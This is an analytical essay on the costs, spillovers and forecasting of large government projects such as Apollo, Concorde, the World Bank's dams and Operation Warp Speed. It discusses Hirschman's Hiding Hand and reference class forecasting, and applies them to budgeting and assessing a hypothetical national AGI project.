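A spillover counts in a project's favour only to the extent that the project caused it. If a company would have developed the same technology five years later anyway, the project deserves credit only for the five years of earlier use. Local gains can also mislead, because a new factory may attract engineers and businesses that would have done equally useful work elsewhere in the country.

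Suppose a government spends €10 billion on a prestigious aircraft. Passengers get benefits worth €2 billion. The engineers also invent a control system that saves other industries €6 billion, but €4 billion of those savings would have come without the aircraft. The region around the factory grows by €4 billion, but €3 billion of that growth has moved from other regions.

| | What supporters count | What the project added nationally |
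|---|---|---|
| Benefits to passengers | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Savings from the control system | €6 billion | €2 billion |
| Growth around the factory | €4 billion | €1 billion |
| Cost | €10 billion | €10 billion |
| Net result | €2 billion gain | €5 billion loss |

The control system and the local growth are real benefits, but the country still loses €5 billion. The government should also ask what else the money could have bought. If €10 billion of ordinary research would have produced benefits of €13 billion, choosing the aircraft left the country €8 billion worse off than choosing the research would have. Even a project that makes a net gain can be a poor choice if the alternatives are better.

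### Seven dollars, or fourteen, for every dollar

Apollo reached the Moon, so its supporters don't need spillovers to excuse a failure. But they have often claimed that it also paid for itself several times over. Hertzfeld's *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment* reviews the studies behind such claims.

The figure of seven dollars for every dollar spent comes from a 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute. The researchers estimated that the $29 billion NASA spent from 1959 to 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987. They took the part of American productivity growth that they couldn't explain by other factors, credited it to research in general, and gave NASA a share in proportion to its spending. This assumed that a dollar of space research was worth as much as any other research dollar, so the study didn't measure the return on NASA's spending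 in particular.

Chase Econometrics, a forecasting company working for NASA, tried to separate the effect of the agency's research from that of other research. In *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, Evans (1976) first estimated how much productive capacity grew each year beyond what extra labour and capital could explain. He then used a statistical regression to relate this growth to NASA research, other research, the mix of industries and how close the economy was to full capacity. His data covered only 15 years, from 1960 to 1974.

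Evans concluded that NASA research earned a return of 43% a year. He estimated that an extra $1 billion in 1975 would not raise capacity at first, but would raise it by $0.26 billion in 1979 and by $4.26 billion in 1984 and every later year. His equation also implies that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity growth almost six times as much as a dollar of other research, which is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that NASA's budget rose in the 1960s and then fell, while American productivity growth was also faster in the 1960s than in the early 1970s. With so few years of data, a regression could easily show an effect of NASA research when the changes in productivity growth had other causes.

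The study's best-known ratio, 14 to 1, also seems misleading. Evans calculated that if NASA spent an extra $1 billion every year from 1975, higher productivity would add $14 billion to national output in 1984. The ratio compares that gain with one year's extra spending, but NASA would have spent an extra $10 billion by then. His productivity gains for all ten years total about $34 billion, or 3.4 to 1, though the gains would continue after 1984. When he put the results into a model of the whole economy, the ten-year gain was about $83 billion, or 8.3 to 1.

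Senator William Proxmire, a critic of government waste, asked GAO to examine the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) found the study useful as exploratory work but concluded that it did not convincingly show that the benefits were as large as stated. Evans had tried 60 versions of his equation and thought even the least favourable one supported his conclusions, but according to Hertzfeld, GAO found the equation very unstable.

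In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with more years and better data. This time, the effect of NASA research was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for an effect in 52 industries and found a positive effect in three, no effect in 16 and a negative effect in 33.

Hertzfeld rightly warns against reading these results as proof that NASA's research was worthless. That research amounted to about a quarter of 1% of national output, less than the error in measuring that output, so the method could neither detect a benefit of this size nor rule one out. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986) reports a wider version of this problem. Economists had found returns to society of more than 40% a year on private research, but could not show comparable returns on federal research, except in some applied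 fields such as agriculture and aeronautics.

NASA now credits its work with $75.6 billion of economic output in fiscal 2023 (Smith, 2024, *NASA Report Reveals Space Exploration, Change Research Boosted Economic Activity*). This is about three times its budget for that year. But such totals usually add up sales at every stage of production, so they count a part once when a supplier sells it and again as part of the finished spacecraft. They also leave out what taxpayers or other agencies would have done with the money.

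### Tang, Teflon and microchips

Popular accounts credit NASA with several products that are older than the agency, which opened in 1958. A DuPont chemist discovered Teflon by accident in 1938, and the Manhattan Project used it in a uranium plant. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral patented Velcro in the 1950s. General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957 and was selling it before John Glenn took it into orbit in 1962. NASA made all three more famous, which probably led to the mistake.

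Microchips are a better example of what NASA contributed. Engineers at two private companies invented them in 1958 and 1959, but Apollo's guidance computer made NASA one of the biggest early customers. Its orders probably helped manufacturers improve the chips and lower prices sooner.

In 1975 Mathematica, the consultancy that had made the economic case for the Shuttle, tried to measure how much NASA had sped up the arrival of four technologies, including microchips and a program for analysing the strength of structures. It credited NASA with benefits of $7 billion over ten years. This was the right question, but Mathematica chose four successes and didn't estimate what they had cost. Even if the figure is right, it is only about a quarter of Apollo's direct cost, and less after adjusting for inflation.

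A 1977 study by another consultancy, Mathtech, covered nine products that NASA had helped companies to adapt. The benefits ranged from three times the cost, for research on how trains move on their tracks, to 340 times, for a zinc-rich paint. However, Mathtech counted only the cost of adapting and transferring each technology, reasoning that NASA would have paid for the original research anyway. The ratios may therefore justify an office that helps companies use NASA's inventions, but not going to the Moon.

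### Space contracts and local industry

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) provides much better evidence. It examines how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing from the 1960s to 1992. A simple comparison would be misleading because NASA hired the most capable companies, which might have grown without its help.

To get around this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to identify the technologies a country needed for spaceflight. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for places and industries already working on similar things. When the space race began, these places and industries became useful to NASA for reasons that had little to do with their commercial prospects. The sample in the 2023 draft of *Moonshot* covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Before 1958, industries doing this kind of work had followed similar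 trends to those that weren't, which supports the comparison.

The favoured industries grew by about 35–50% relative to others, according to an interview in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the growth didn't spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the favoured industries did not become measurably more productive. New technology often takes decades to spread, so the effects of a large spillover should have grown over time, but Kantor and Whalley found that the effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than in the 1960s.

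Florida State University (2026) reports that each dollar of space spending raised output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. Kantor and Whalley also checked whether the local gains were offset by losses elsewhere. Inventors moved towards the space industries, but too few did so to make the national effect very different from the local one.

The study covers only manufacturing, so it would miss most of the value of better weather forecasts, for example. It also leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its spending at universities and benefits to other countries. Universities employed less than 2% of the people working for NASA in 1965, but their research may have been unusually likely to spread. Comparisons between places also can't easily detect an invention that helped everyone equally. The results are strong evidence against large spillovers around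 NASA's contractors, but weaker evidence about the benefits of spaceflight as a whole.

Whalley sensibly concludes that people should judge a project like Apollo by how much they value its mission. For someone who thinks beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was worth less than $309 billion, the spillovers in this evidence are too small to make up the difference.

### Wartime research contracts

The best evidence for large spillovers comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran dozens of programmes besides its early work on the bomb. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all 2,254 of its contracts and traced the resulting patents. They compared county-technology pairs, such as electronics in one Massachusetts county, by the share of their wartime patents that the agency had funded.

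Before the war, the heavily funded pairs followed the same trend as the others. By 1970 they were producing 40–50% more patents a year than pairs with no funding. Gross and Sampat argue that the agency chose projects for their military use and paid little attention to commercial promise, so it was not simply funding pairs that would have grown anyway. The growth also didn't depend on continued government research funding in the same places. New companies started up or moved in, and inventors who had never worked for the agency began to patent more.

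Local growth could still have displaced growth in other regions. Gross and Sampat say they cannot separate new jobs from "share-stealing". They also compared patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France. In the technologies that the agency had funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50% more. This suggests a national gain in invention, although Cold War spending on military electronics may explain some of it. Patents also measure benefits imperfectly, since many are worth little and some useful knowledge is never patented.

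These results don't support using the Manhattan Project as an economic model, because only about one in eight of the patents in the study came from it. Many of the others involved radar, communications and electronics, which had a wide range of civilian uses. The agency's contracts cost a little over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, roughly a thirtieth of what Apollo cost. A government that wants spillovers would do better to copy the agency's broad range of research than to copy the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

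Kantor suggests that Apollo had small spillovers because it combined existing ideas and did little basic science. This can't be the whole explanation, because the wartime agency also paid mainly for applied research. The agency's work in many young fields at once may matter more. The two studies also measure different things. NASA's patents increased too, so Apollo would have looked better in a study of patents alone than it does in a study of productivity.

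Defenders of public projects can also cite a 2025 paper by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, which puts the returns to society from non-defence federal research at 140–210%, according to ITIF (2025). This is an average over many programmes, including NASA's, so it can't show that any one of them paid off. If ordinary public research earns that much, a prestige project should be held to a similarly high return, because the government could have funded ordinary research instead.

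A national AGI project would have a stronger claim to broad benefits than Concorde or Apollo, since almost every industry could use its product. But most of those benefits would depend on the project reaching its technical goal. Companies are also developing the same technology with their own money, so the project would deserve credit only for the benefits that it brought sooner, spread more widely or made safer than the companies would have.

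## Hirschman's Hiding Hand

Defenders of ambitious projects sometimes accept that planners badly underestimated the costs, but argue that the mistake was useful because accurate forecasts would have scared people away from projects that turned out well. If so, the long record of overruns is weaker evidence against such projects. The economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known version of this argument.

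### The paper mill and the bamboo

*The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill opened in 1953 to make pulp from the bamboo forests upriver, which supplied about 85% of its raw material. A few years later the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead stalks fell apart on their way down the river, and new shoots needed years to grow to a useful size.

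The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then collected bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and got permission to test faster-growing plants on six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

Hirschman argued that people underestimate their own ingenuity, because nobody can count on a creative solution before someone has thought of it. Suppose a project will run into problems costing €50 million, and its engineers will find solutions worth €60 million. Planners who foresee neither will go ahead and end up €10 million better off than they expected, but if they foresee only the problems, they may turn the project down. Hirschman called whatever conceals the problems the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

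Hirschman thought the difficulties should stay hidden until planners had committed too much money and prestige to walk away. He compared two colonial projects in East Africa. The Groundnut Scheme ran into trouble early, and its managers abandoned it within a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda also had lean years, but its managers had a dam to pay for and went looking for new customers, first in Kenya and then in smaller towns. Hirschman conceded that the station's survival didn't prove it had been a good investment.

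### Eleven projects that had survived

Hirschman studied 11 projects financed by the World Bank, chosen to cover a range of industries and regions. Each had to have been operating for several years, which excluded projects that collapsed during construction or soon after opening. Most of the cases in which nobody found a solution in time would have been among the excluded projects.

Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) adds evidence from Hirschman's letters and field notes, which the historian Jeremy Adelman had examined. Many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him their projects had failed. Walter Salant, an economist at the Brookings Institution, warned him that he had covered only cases in which people underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but he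 didn't tell his readers.

The paper mill survived the loss of its bamboo but went on to lose money throughout the 1970s. Eleven cases chosen this way can show that ingenuity sometimes rescues a project, but not how often it does.

### Flyvbjerg's test

Flyvbjerg tested the idea by asking whether a project's benefits had exceeded their forecast by a larger percentage than its costs had. Denmark's Great Belt bridge passes because its benefits were 90% above forecast, while its costs were 45% above.

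Flyvbjerg used the same 2,062 public projects as in his later study with Bester, though only 327 had figures for both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) report in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* that 22% of the 327 met the condition and 78% failed it, which Flyvbjerg elsewhere rounds to 80%. Bridges had the highest pass rate, at 38%, and none of the four bus projects passed. On average, costs were 53% above forecast and benefits were 11% below.

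Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the more common pattern the Malevolent Hiding Hand. In their view, planners are usually too optimistic about both the problems they will face and their ability to solve them, so the two errors add up, whereas Hirschman expected them to cancel out.

Hirschman also thought planners would learn from these experiences and eventually stop needing to be fooled. Flyvbjerg disputes this because cost estimates haven't improved over the decades. This is weak evidence, since the data compare different planners in different countries and don't follow the same people from one project to the next.

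### Whether a few winners repay the losers

In 2016, Flyvbjerg compared the net gains of the fifth of projects that passed his test with the net losses of those that failed. The losses were larger, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester considered and rejected a comparison with start-up investing, in which an investor can lose money on most companies and still get rich from one.

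However, this was a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results and ignores how far apart they are, so it can't show whether a few huge gains covered the other projects' losses. Suppose three projects gain €10 million each, a fourth gains €2 billion, and sixteen others lose €50 million each. Together the twenty projects make a net €1.23 billion. But three of the four gains are smaller than every loss, so a test based on ranks would suggest that the losses were larger.

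The averages are better evidence because they include any huge winners, and average benefits were still 11% below forecast. The extreme results in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data were also nearly all on the cost side. This makes sense for infrastructure, since a road fills up long before it carries a hundred times the forecast traffic, while nothing similar limits its cost. The averages count a small road as much as a large dam, so they can't settle the question in money terms, but they suggest that public works are quite unlike start-ups.

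Research can be much more like start-ups, where a few successes pay for many failures. In the National Research Council's review of federal energy programmes, a tiny share of the spending produced benefits that more than paid for all the rest. The government could rely on a few winners because it had funded many projects and the best ones were cheap. But a crash programme that takes most of the available money is a single bet, and if it fails there may be no winner to cover the loss.

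### Three replies and an answer

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls Flyvbjerg's test a straw man. He finds it ironic that Flyvbjerg used costs and benefits to refute the Hiding Hand, which Hirschman devised partly as an argument against cost-benefit analysis. He also objects that the test ignores a project's benefits over its full life, its unintended effects, and how managers solved their problems.

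Ika then assessed the management of 161 World Bank projects separately from their eventual success. A project that was badly over budget or late counted for the Hiding Hand if it still achieved its purpose and against it if it did not. About 13% of the projects (roughly 21) fell into the first group and 3% (about five) into the second. The other 135 or so fit neither description.

In *The Hiding Hand*, Room (2018) accepts that Hirschman argued his case poorly but thinks much of his wider approach to development is still valuable. Philipp Lepenies argued that Hirschman disliked general principles and never meant the Hiding Hand as a theory to be tested.

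Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replies that he never denied the Hiding Hand exists, since he found it in a fifth of projects. Hirschman had written that people "typically" take on tasks because they look easier than they are, and Flyvbjerg reasonably treats this as a claim about frequency. He also cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, usually add 10–20%. Even if planners had forecast none of these benefits, an extra 20% would raise average benefits in Flyvbjerg's sample only from 89% of the forecast to 107%, while costs averaged 153% of the forecast.

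Flyvbjerg's best objection to Ika's figures is that they come from memory. World Bank supervisors each recalled a project and rated it on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember their work as having gone better than it did, and they may also prefer to recall projects that survived. Flyvbjerg also objects that Ika counted four of the seven points as success and three as failure, but this matters less. If supervisors had rated both management and results at random, the uneven scale would have favoured the Hiding Hand by four to three, while Ika's ratio was about four to one.

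### The World Bank's dams

In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) used the bank's own appraisals and completion reports rather than relying on memory. They studied 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015 and estimated whether each dam's benefits over 40 years exceeded its costs.

Of the 43 dams in the study, 23 had cost overruns above 10%. Fourteen of these (33% of all 43) were still worth building and nine (21%) were not, and the study classes the two groups as benevolent and malevolent respectively. In this sample, the 14 produced net gains of $11.3 billion, far more than the $2.3 billion lost on the nine.

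Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the $11.3 billion to the ingenuity of the dams' managers, but they didn't measure ingenuity. They valued each dam's electricity at what it would have cost to generate with fossil fuels, so a dam becomes more valuable when fuel prices rise more than planners expected, even without any ingenuity from its managers. This may also help explain why their result was the opposite of Flyvbjerg's on his condition that benefits exceed forecasts by more than costs do. In their sample, benefits exceeded forecasts by more than 80% on average and costs by a little over 50%, while only 18% of the 78 dams in Flyvbjerg's data met the condition. Flyvbjerg compared the electricity generated in the first year with the forecast, so his measure of benefits leaves out fuel prices.

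They also warn that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most lenders do, and suggest this may be why so many dams survived their overruns. If so, the dams are poor evidence that ignorance is beneficial.

### Why the tests disagree

In Hirschman's story, the project was worth doing, but the planners would have rejected it if they had known the true cost. None of the tests checks both claims. The four invented projects below each had a forecast cost of 100.

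| Project | Forecast benefits | Actual cost | Actual benefits | Passes Flyvbjerg's test | Counts as benevolent in the dam study | Fits Hirschman's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 120 | 150 | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mill | 120 | 150 | 160 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dam | 300 | 150 | 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Road | 120 | 90 | 115 | Yes | No | No |

The mill turned out to be worth building, though planners would have rejected it if they had known its true cost of 150. Yet it fails Flyvbjerg's test because its benefits overran by less than its costs. The dam was also worth building, but planners forecast benefits of 300 and would have approved it at its true cost, so they didn't need to be fooled. The road passes Flyvbjerg's test even though it finished under budget and had no hidden difficulty.

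So neither 22% nor 33% measures how often an accurate cost estimate would have stopped a good project. Flyvbjerg's published data can't supply that figure because, as Välilä points out, they omit the value of the benefits. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins had forecasts for each dam and could have counted the cases. But even a high count wouldn't justify keeping planners ignorant, since that ignorance also leads them to approve projects like the nine dams that lost money.

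### What a promoter can take from the idea

Promoters can fairly say that an overrun doesn't make a project a failure, and that forecasters may overlook solutions as well as problems. They can also ask for time and money to deal with surprises. Hirschman recommended running some projects as pilots to gain experience gradually.

The Hiding Hand can't be a reason to approve a project, because a promoter who cites it already suspects that the estimate is too low. When San Francisco's new transit terminal went about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown wrote that "the first budget is really just a down payment" and that everyone had known the real cost would be higher. Brown was describing strategic misrepresentation rather than the honest mistake Hirschman had in mind. A promoter who believes that engineers will solve the problems can include both the problems and the likely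 solutions in the estimate, where others can check them.

Hirschman also described what he called "pseudo-imitation", in which promoters present a new project as a copy of a famous success. After the Second World War, planners in Brazil, Colombia, Iran and India compared their river schemes to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that built dams in the 1930s, although the rivers had little in common. Hirschman thought such comparisons could help nervous governments get started, but warned that they could become a habit. Calling an AI programme a new Manhattan Project reassures people in much the same way.

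The Hiding Hand is supposed to correct a lack of confidence, and Hirschman expected it to be less useful in rich countries, where invention is routine. The leaders of a national AGI project are unlikely to lack confidence. If they already overestimate what their researchers can do, hiding the difficulties from them would make the error worse.

Hirschman's argument is weakest where a failure can't be repaired. The paper mill could buy pulp abroad while its managers looked for other plants to use, and the worst outcome was a bankrupt mill. If developers lost control of a very capable AI system before discovering a serious flaw in it, they might have no chance to look for a solution. They would need to find such problems while they could still stop, but the Hiding Hand depends on problems staying hidden until stopping is too costly.

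## Which past projects should a forecast for a national AGI project use?

A planner who doesn't want to rely on the Hiding Hand can look up how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how Daniel Kahneman learned the value of this while helping to write a curriculum for Israeli schools. His team members each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, the most experienced member recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish the curriculum, which schools rarely used.

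### How the method works

Kahneman's colleague had made a rough reference class forecast. To make one properly, planners choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one. They then work out how often those projects overran, and by how much. They place the new project in that distribution by deciding how much risk of an overrun they can accept. They may adjust the result only if they have evidence that they are better or worse at estimating than the people who ran the earlier projects.

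Flyvbjerg applied this to British transport, using a class of 172 roads. The builders of a new road should add 15% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 32% to cut the risk of an overrun to 20%. A government building many roads can use the lower figure, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. A single huge project should use the higher figure, because it has no other projects to offset its overrun.

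Consultants first used these figures in 2004, to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for risk, which made about £320 million. The consultants calculated that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line that opened in 2014 was shorter than planned and had cost £776 million, which suggests that even the consultants were too optimistic.

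### The method's record

Britain has required forecasts of this kind for large transport projects since the early 2000s. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 projects approved under the rule with a Treasury study of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British planners aimed to finish half of their projects within budget and finished 62%. American planners, who didn't use the method, aimed for 70% and finished 53%.

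This comparison probably overstates how well the method works. The earlier sample covered public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have small overruns. Park also counted only completed projects, so the sample leaves out HS2, a British high-speed railway still under construction. HS2's estimated cost rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020 (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024, *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making*). The method can also reduce overruns by raising budgets, without making any project cheaper.

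Denmark used reference class forecasting to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner for replacing all its railway signals. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) reports that managers later expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had promised. Themsen concludes that the estimate was inaccurate. We can't tell from one case whether the method usually fails, but here the reserve did little to keep the project on schedule.

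*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which Britain's Department for Transport published in 2021, reviews studies of dams, buildings and wind farms. It finds that forecasting from a class of past projects beats conventional forecasting when the class is similar to the new project and large enough, and that 20 to 30 projects are enough. Flyvbjerg's own consultancy wrote the report, so it was not a neutral judge of the method. But the two conditions seem right, and both are hard to meet for a national AGI project.

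### One project, many classes

A national AGI project would be a building programme, a computing project and a research effort, and perhaps a weapons programme too. Each class of past projects gives a different forecast, and even a small change of class can matter. Figures from Britain's National Infrastructure Commission show an average cost overrun of 95% for nuclear plants with pressurised-water reactors but 179% for those with boiling-water reactors. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) rules out forecasting from past projects for plants with radically different designs.

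This lets advocates on either side choose a reference class that suits them. Supporters of the project can compare it with Apollo, and opponents can compare it with ITER. Both should have to explain which features justify the comparison and check whether those features were associated with success in other projects.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is the best recent example of a successful crash programme. President Trump announced it in May 2020 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Officials wanted 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. They committed about $18 billion, backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the launch.

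By the end of January, companies had released about 64 million doses, so the programme missed its delivery target by almost 80%. The government also can't take all the credit, because Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, accepted a federal order worth nearly $2 billion but no federal money for development. Still, the programme met its technical goal remarkably fast and probably saved a great many lives.

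Warp Speed could draw on decades of research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA. In 1997 President Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years. That goal was as easy to check as Warp Speed's, but HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system. Ten years later there was still no vaccine. Clinton's effort had less money and urgency, but scientists also knew much less about how to make such a vaccine work.

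### Comparing the cases

The table compares Warp Speed with 13 earlier projects. "Single customer" means the project didn't need many independent buyers or users to want its product. "Repeatable units" means most of the work was doing or making much the same thing many times.

| Project | Science known at the start | One checkable goal | Single customer | Repeatable units | Rival | Technical goal |
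|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Germany, as people feared | Met |
| Apollo | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Soviet Union | Met |
| Soviet Moon landing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | United States | Missed |
| Iraq's bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Regional enemies | Missed |
| Space Shuttle | Mostly | No | No | No | None at first | Met |
| American synthetic fuels | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ordinary oil | Missed |
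| Clinch River reactor | Partly | Yes | No | No | Ordinary reactors | Missed |
| French reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Met |
| Large Hadron Collider | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | American colliders | Met |
| ITER | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Fusion companies, recently | Unfinished |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Celera | Met |
| Strategic Computing | No | No | Partly | No | Japan | Missed |
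| Concorde | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Boeing | Met |
| Operation Warp Speed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other countries' vaccines | Met |
| National AGI project | Mostly for capability, less for safety | No | Depends on its purpose | Data centres only | China and AI companies | |

Eleven of the 14 past projects started with science that people mostly understood, and eight of those met their technical goal. None of the three that started without that understanding has met its goal. The three projects made up largely of repeatable units all succeeded. Having a checkable goal doesn't separate the successes from the failures, because nearly every project had one. Having a rival doesn't either, because some projects with rivals succeeded and others failed. Having a single customer seems to matter more for benefits than for technical success, since the Shuttle and Concorde both flew but attracted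 far less demand than planners had forecast.

These are well-known cases, and the entries are rough judgements that hindsight may have influenced, so eight successes out of 14 should not be read as the success rate of state projects. But the table suggests that a national AGI project would be better placed to build data centres than to do safety research.

### How large the project would be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a national AI project could be. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's peak share during Apollo about $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculated that if the government spent close to the higher figure for three years, it could assemble computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. That would be enough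 to train a single model with at least 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Berg and Ho thought this was possible by the end of 2027. No such project has started, so that date is out of reach, but the estimate is still useful for judging how large one could be.

A national AGI project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, including cooling. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1.04 gigawatts, excluding cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If cooling is treated the same way for both, the national project would be six or seven times as large.

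The real gap may be much wider. Berg and Ho appear to assume that chips working at 40% of their maximum speed draw only 40% of their maximum power, which is too low. Epoch AI predicts that Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, will have the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s and use 1.5 gigawatts when complete. At that ratio, 27 million H100s would need nearly 23 gigawatts. Newer chips will be more efficient, so the true figure probably lies between Berg and Ho's estimate and 23 gigawatts. They concluded that electricity wouldn't be a bottleneck, partly because companies planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would be enough for their estimate but far too little for 23 gigawatts.

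### Forecasting the parts separately

Data centres and chips would take most of the money. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced campuses that would each need over 100 megawatts, and compares their progress with the original plans. Once companies have finished enough of these campuses, they could become the best reference class for the buildings. For the power supply, a forecast could use the findings of researchers at Boston University that energy projects cost on average 40% more to build than planned, and nuclear plants 102.5% more. A project that relied on new reactors would therefore have a much larger risk of going over budget than one that used gas.

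Chips are standard products, so the government's main concerns would be price and supply. Berg and Ho warn that such a large order could raise prices, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off deliveries just when the government most wanted the project.

Software belongs with other IT projects, most of which finish close to budget while a few go far over. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that overruns on 4,677 of these projects follow a power law, a distribution with a very fat tail. Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the fitted share costing more than *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2)⁻¹·³. This implies that about 12% of them cost more than ten times the estimate, and the real tail was even fatter. The paper suggests that extreme overruns occur because the parts of a computer system depend on one another,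 so one fault can set off a chain of others.

No comparable data exist for security or for merging private laboratories. Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's secrets, and Barnett and Scher still list the protection of AI models and algorithms as an open research question. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American AI computing resources would give one project four to five times as much computing power as the largest company project, and would bring progress forward by about a year. But owning the chips wouldn't make rival research teams work well together. The Soviet Moon programme's leaders couldn't make its rocket designers cooperate, even though they all worked for the same state.

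Open-ended research is the hardest part to forecast. Training larger models now seems close to the "runway" stage that Levin and Maas describe, although Berg and Ho point out that engineers still need time-consuming trial runs. Making very capable models safe is probably further from that stage, because researchers don't yet agree on all the parts of the problem.

### One forecast under two classes

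Suppose the government plans to spend $122 billion a year for three years, or $366 billion in total. The Department for Transport's report gives overruns for both IT projects and buildings, and a national AGI project could plausibly belong to either class.

| | IT projects | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the class | 5,303 | 149 |
| Median overrun | 0% | 13% |
| Budget for an even chance of no overrun | $366 billion | $414 billion |
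| Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within | 50% | 84% |
| Budget for an 80% chance of no overrun | $549 billion | $673 billion |

A cautious government would therefore need $124 billion more if it treated the project as a building rather than as IT, which is slightly more than a year's planned spending.

The schedule depends even more on the choice of reference class. Among IT projects worldwide, the median delay was zero, and 80% ran no more than 58% late. Among 36 British IT projects, the median delay was 51%, and 80% ran no more than 140% late. For an 80% chance of finishing on time, a project planned for three years would need 4.7 years based on the worldwide data, but 7.2 years based on the British data.

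The IT figures are also a poor match for a project this large. In the sample that Flyvbjerg and colleagues analysed, the median estimate was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million, about one six-hundredth of $366 billion. The worst overrun came from a project that was estimated at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The sample also excludes cancelled projects.

These forecasts don't estimate the chance that the project would build AGI at all. One possible reference class for that is the 21 national nuclear bomb programmes on Jo and Gartzke's list, about half of which succeeded. Another is the three large programmes that tried to reproduce human thought or the human brain (Japan's Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and the Human Brain Project), all of which missed that goal. This doesn't prove that the odds are very low, since three independent projects with a 50% chance each would all fail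 one time in eight. An honest forecaster would have to give a wide range, perhaps from one in ten to two in three, and say which class each end came from.

### Whether AI is different

A defender of the project can object that the computing programmes are outdated comparisons. Engineers already have AI systems that work, and companies already build enormous data centres. Unlike the product of any earlier crash programme, AI systems also do part of the research needed to design their successors.

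Project managers often exaggerate how unusual their projects are, a tendency researchers call uniqueness bias. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The projects rated most unusual were also far more likely to have an extreme overrun, but the ratings had no significant link with delays or benefits. The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or higher and found at least one for each.

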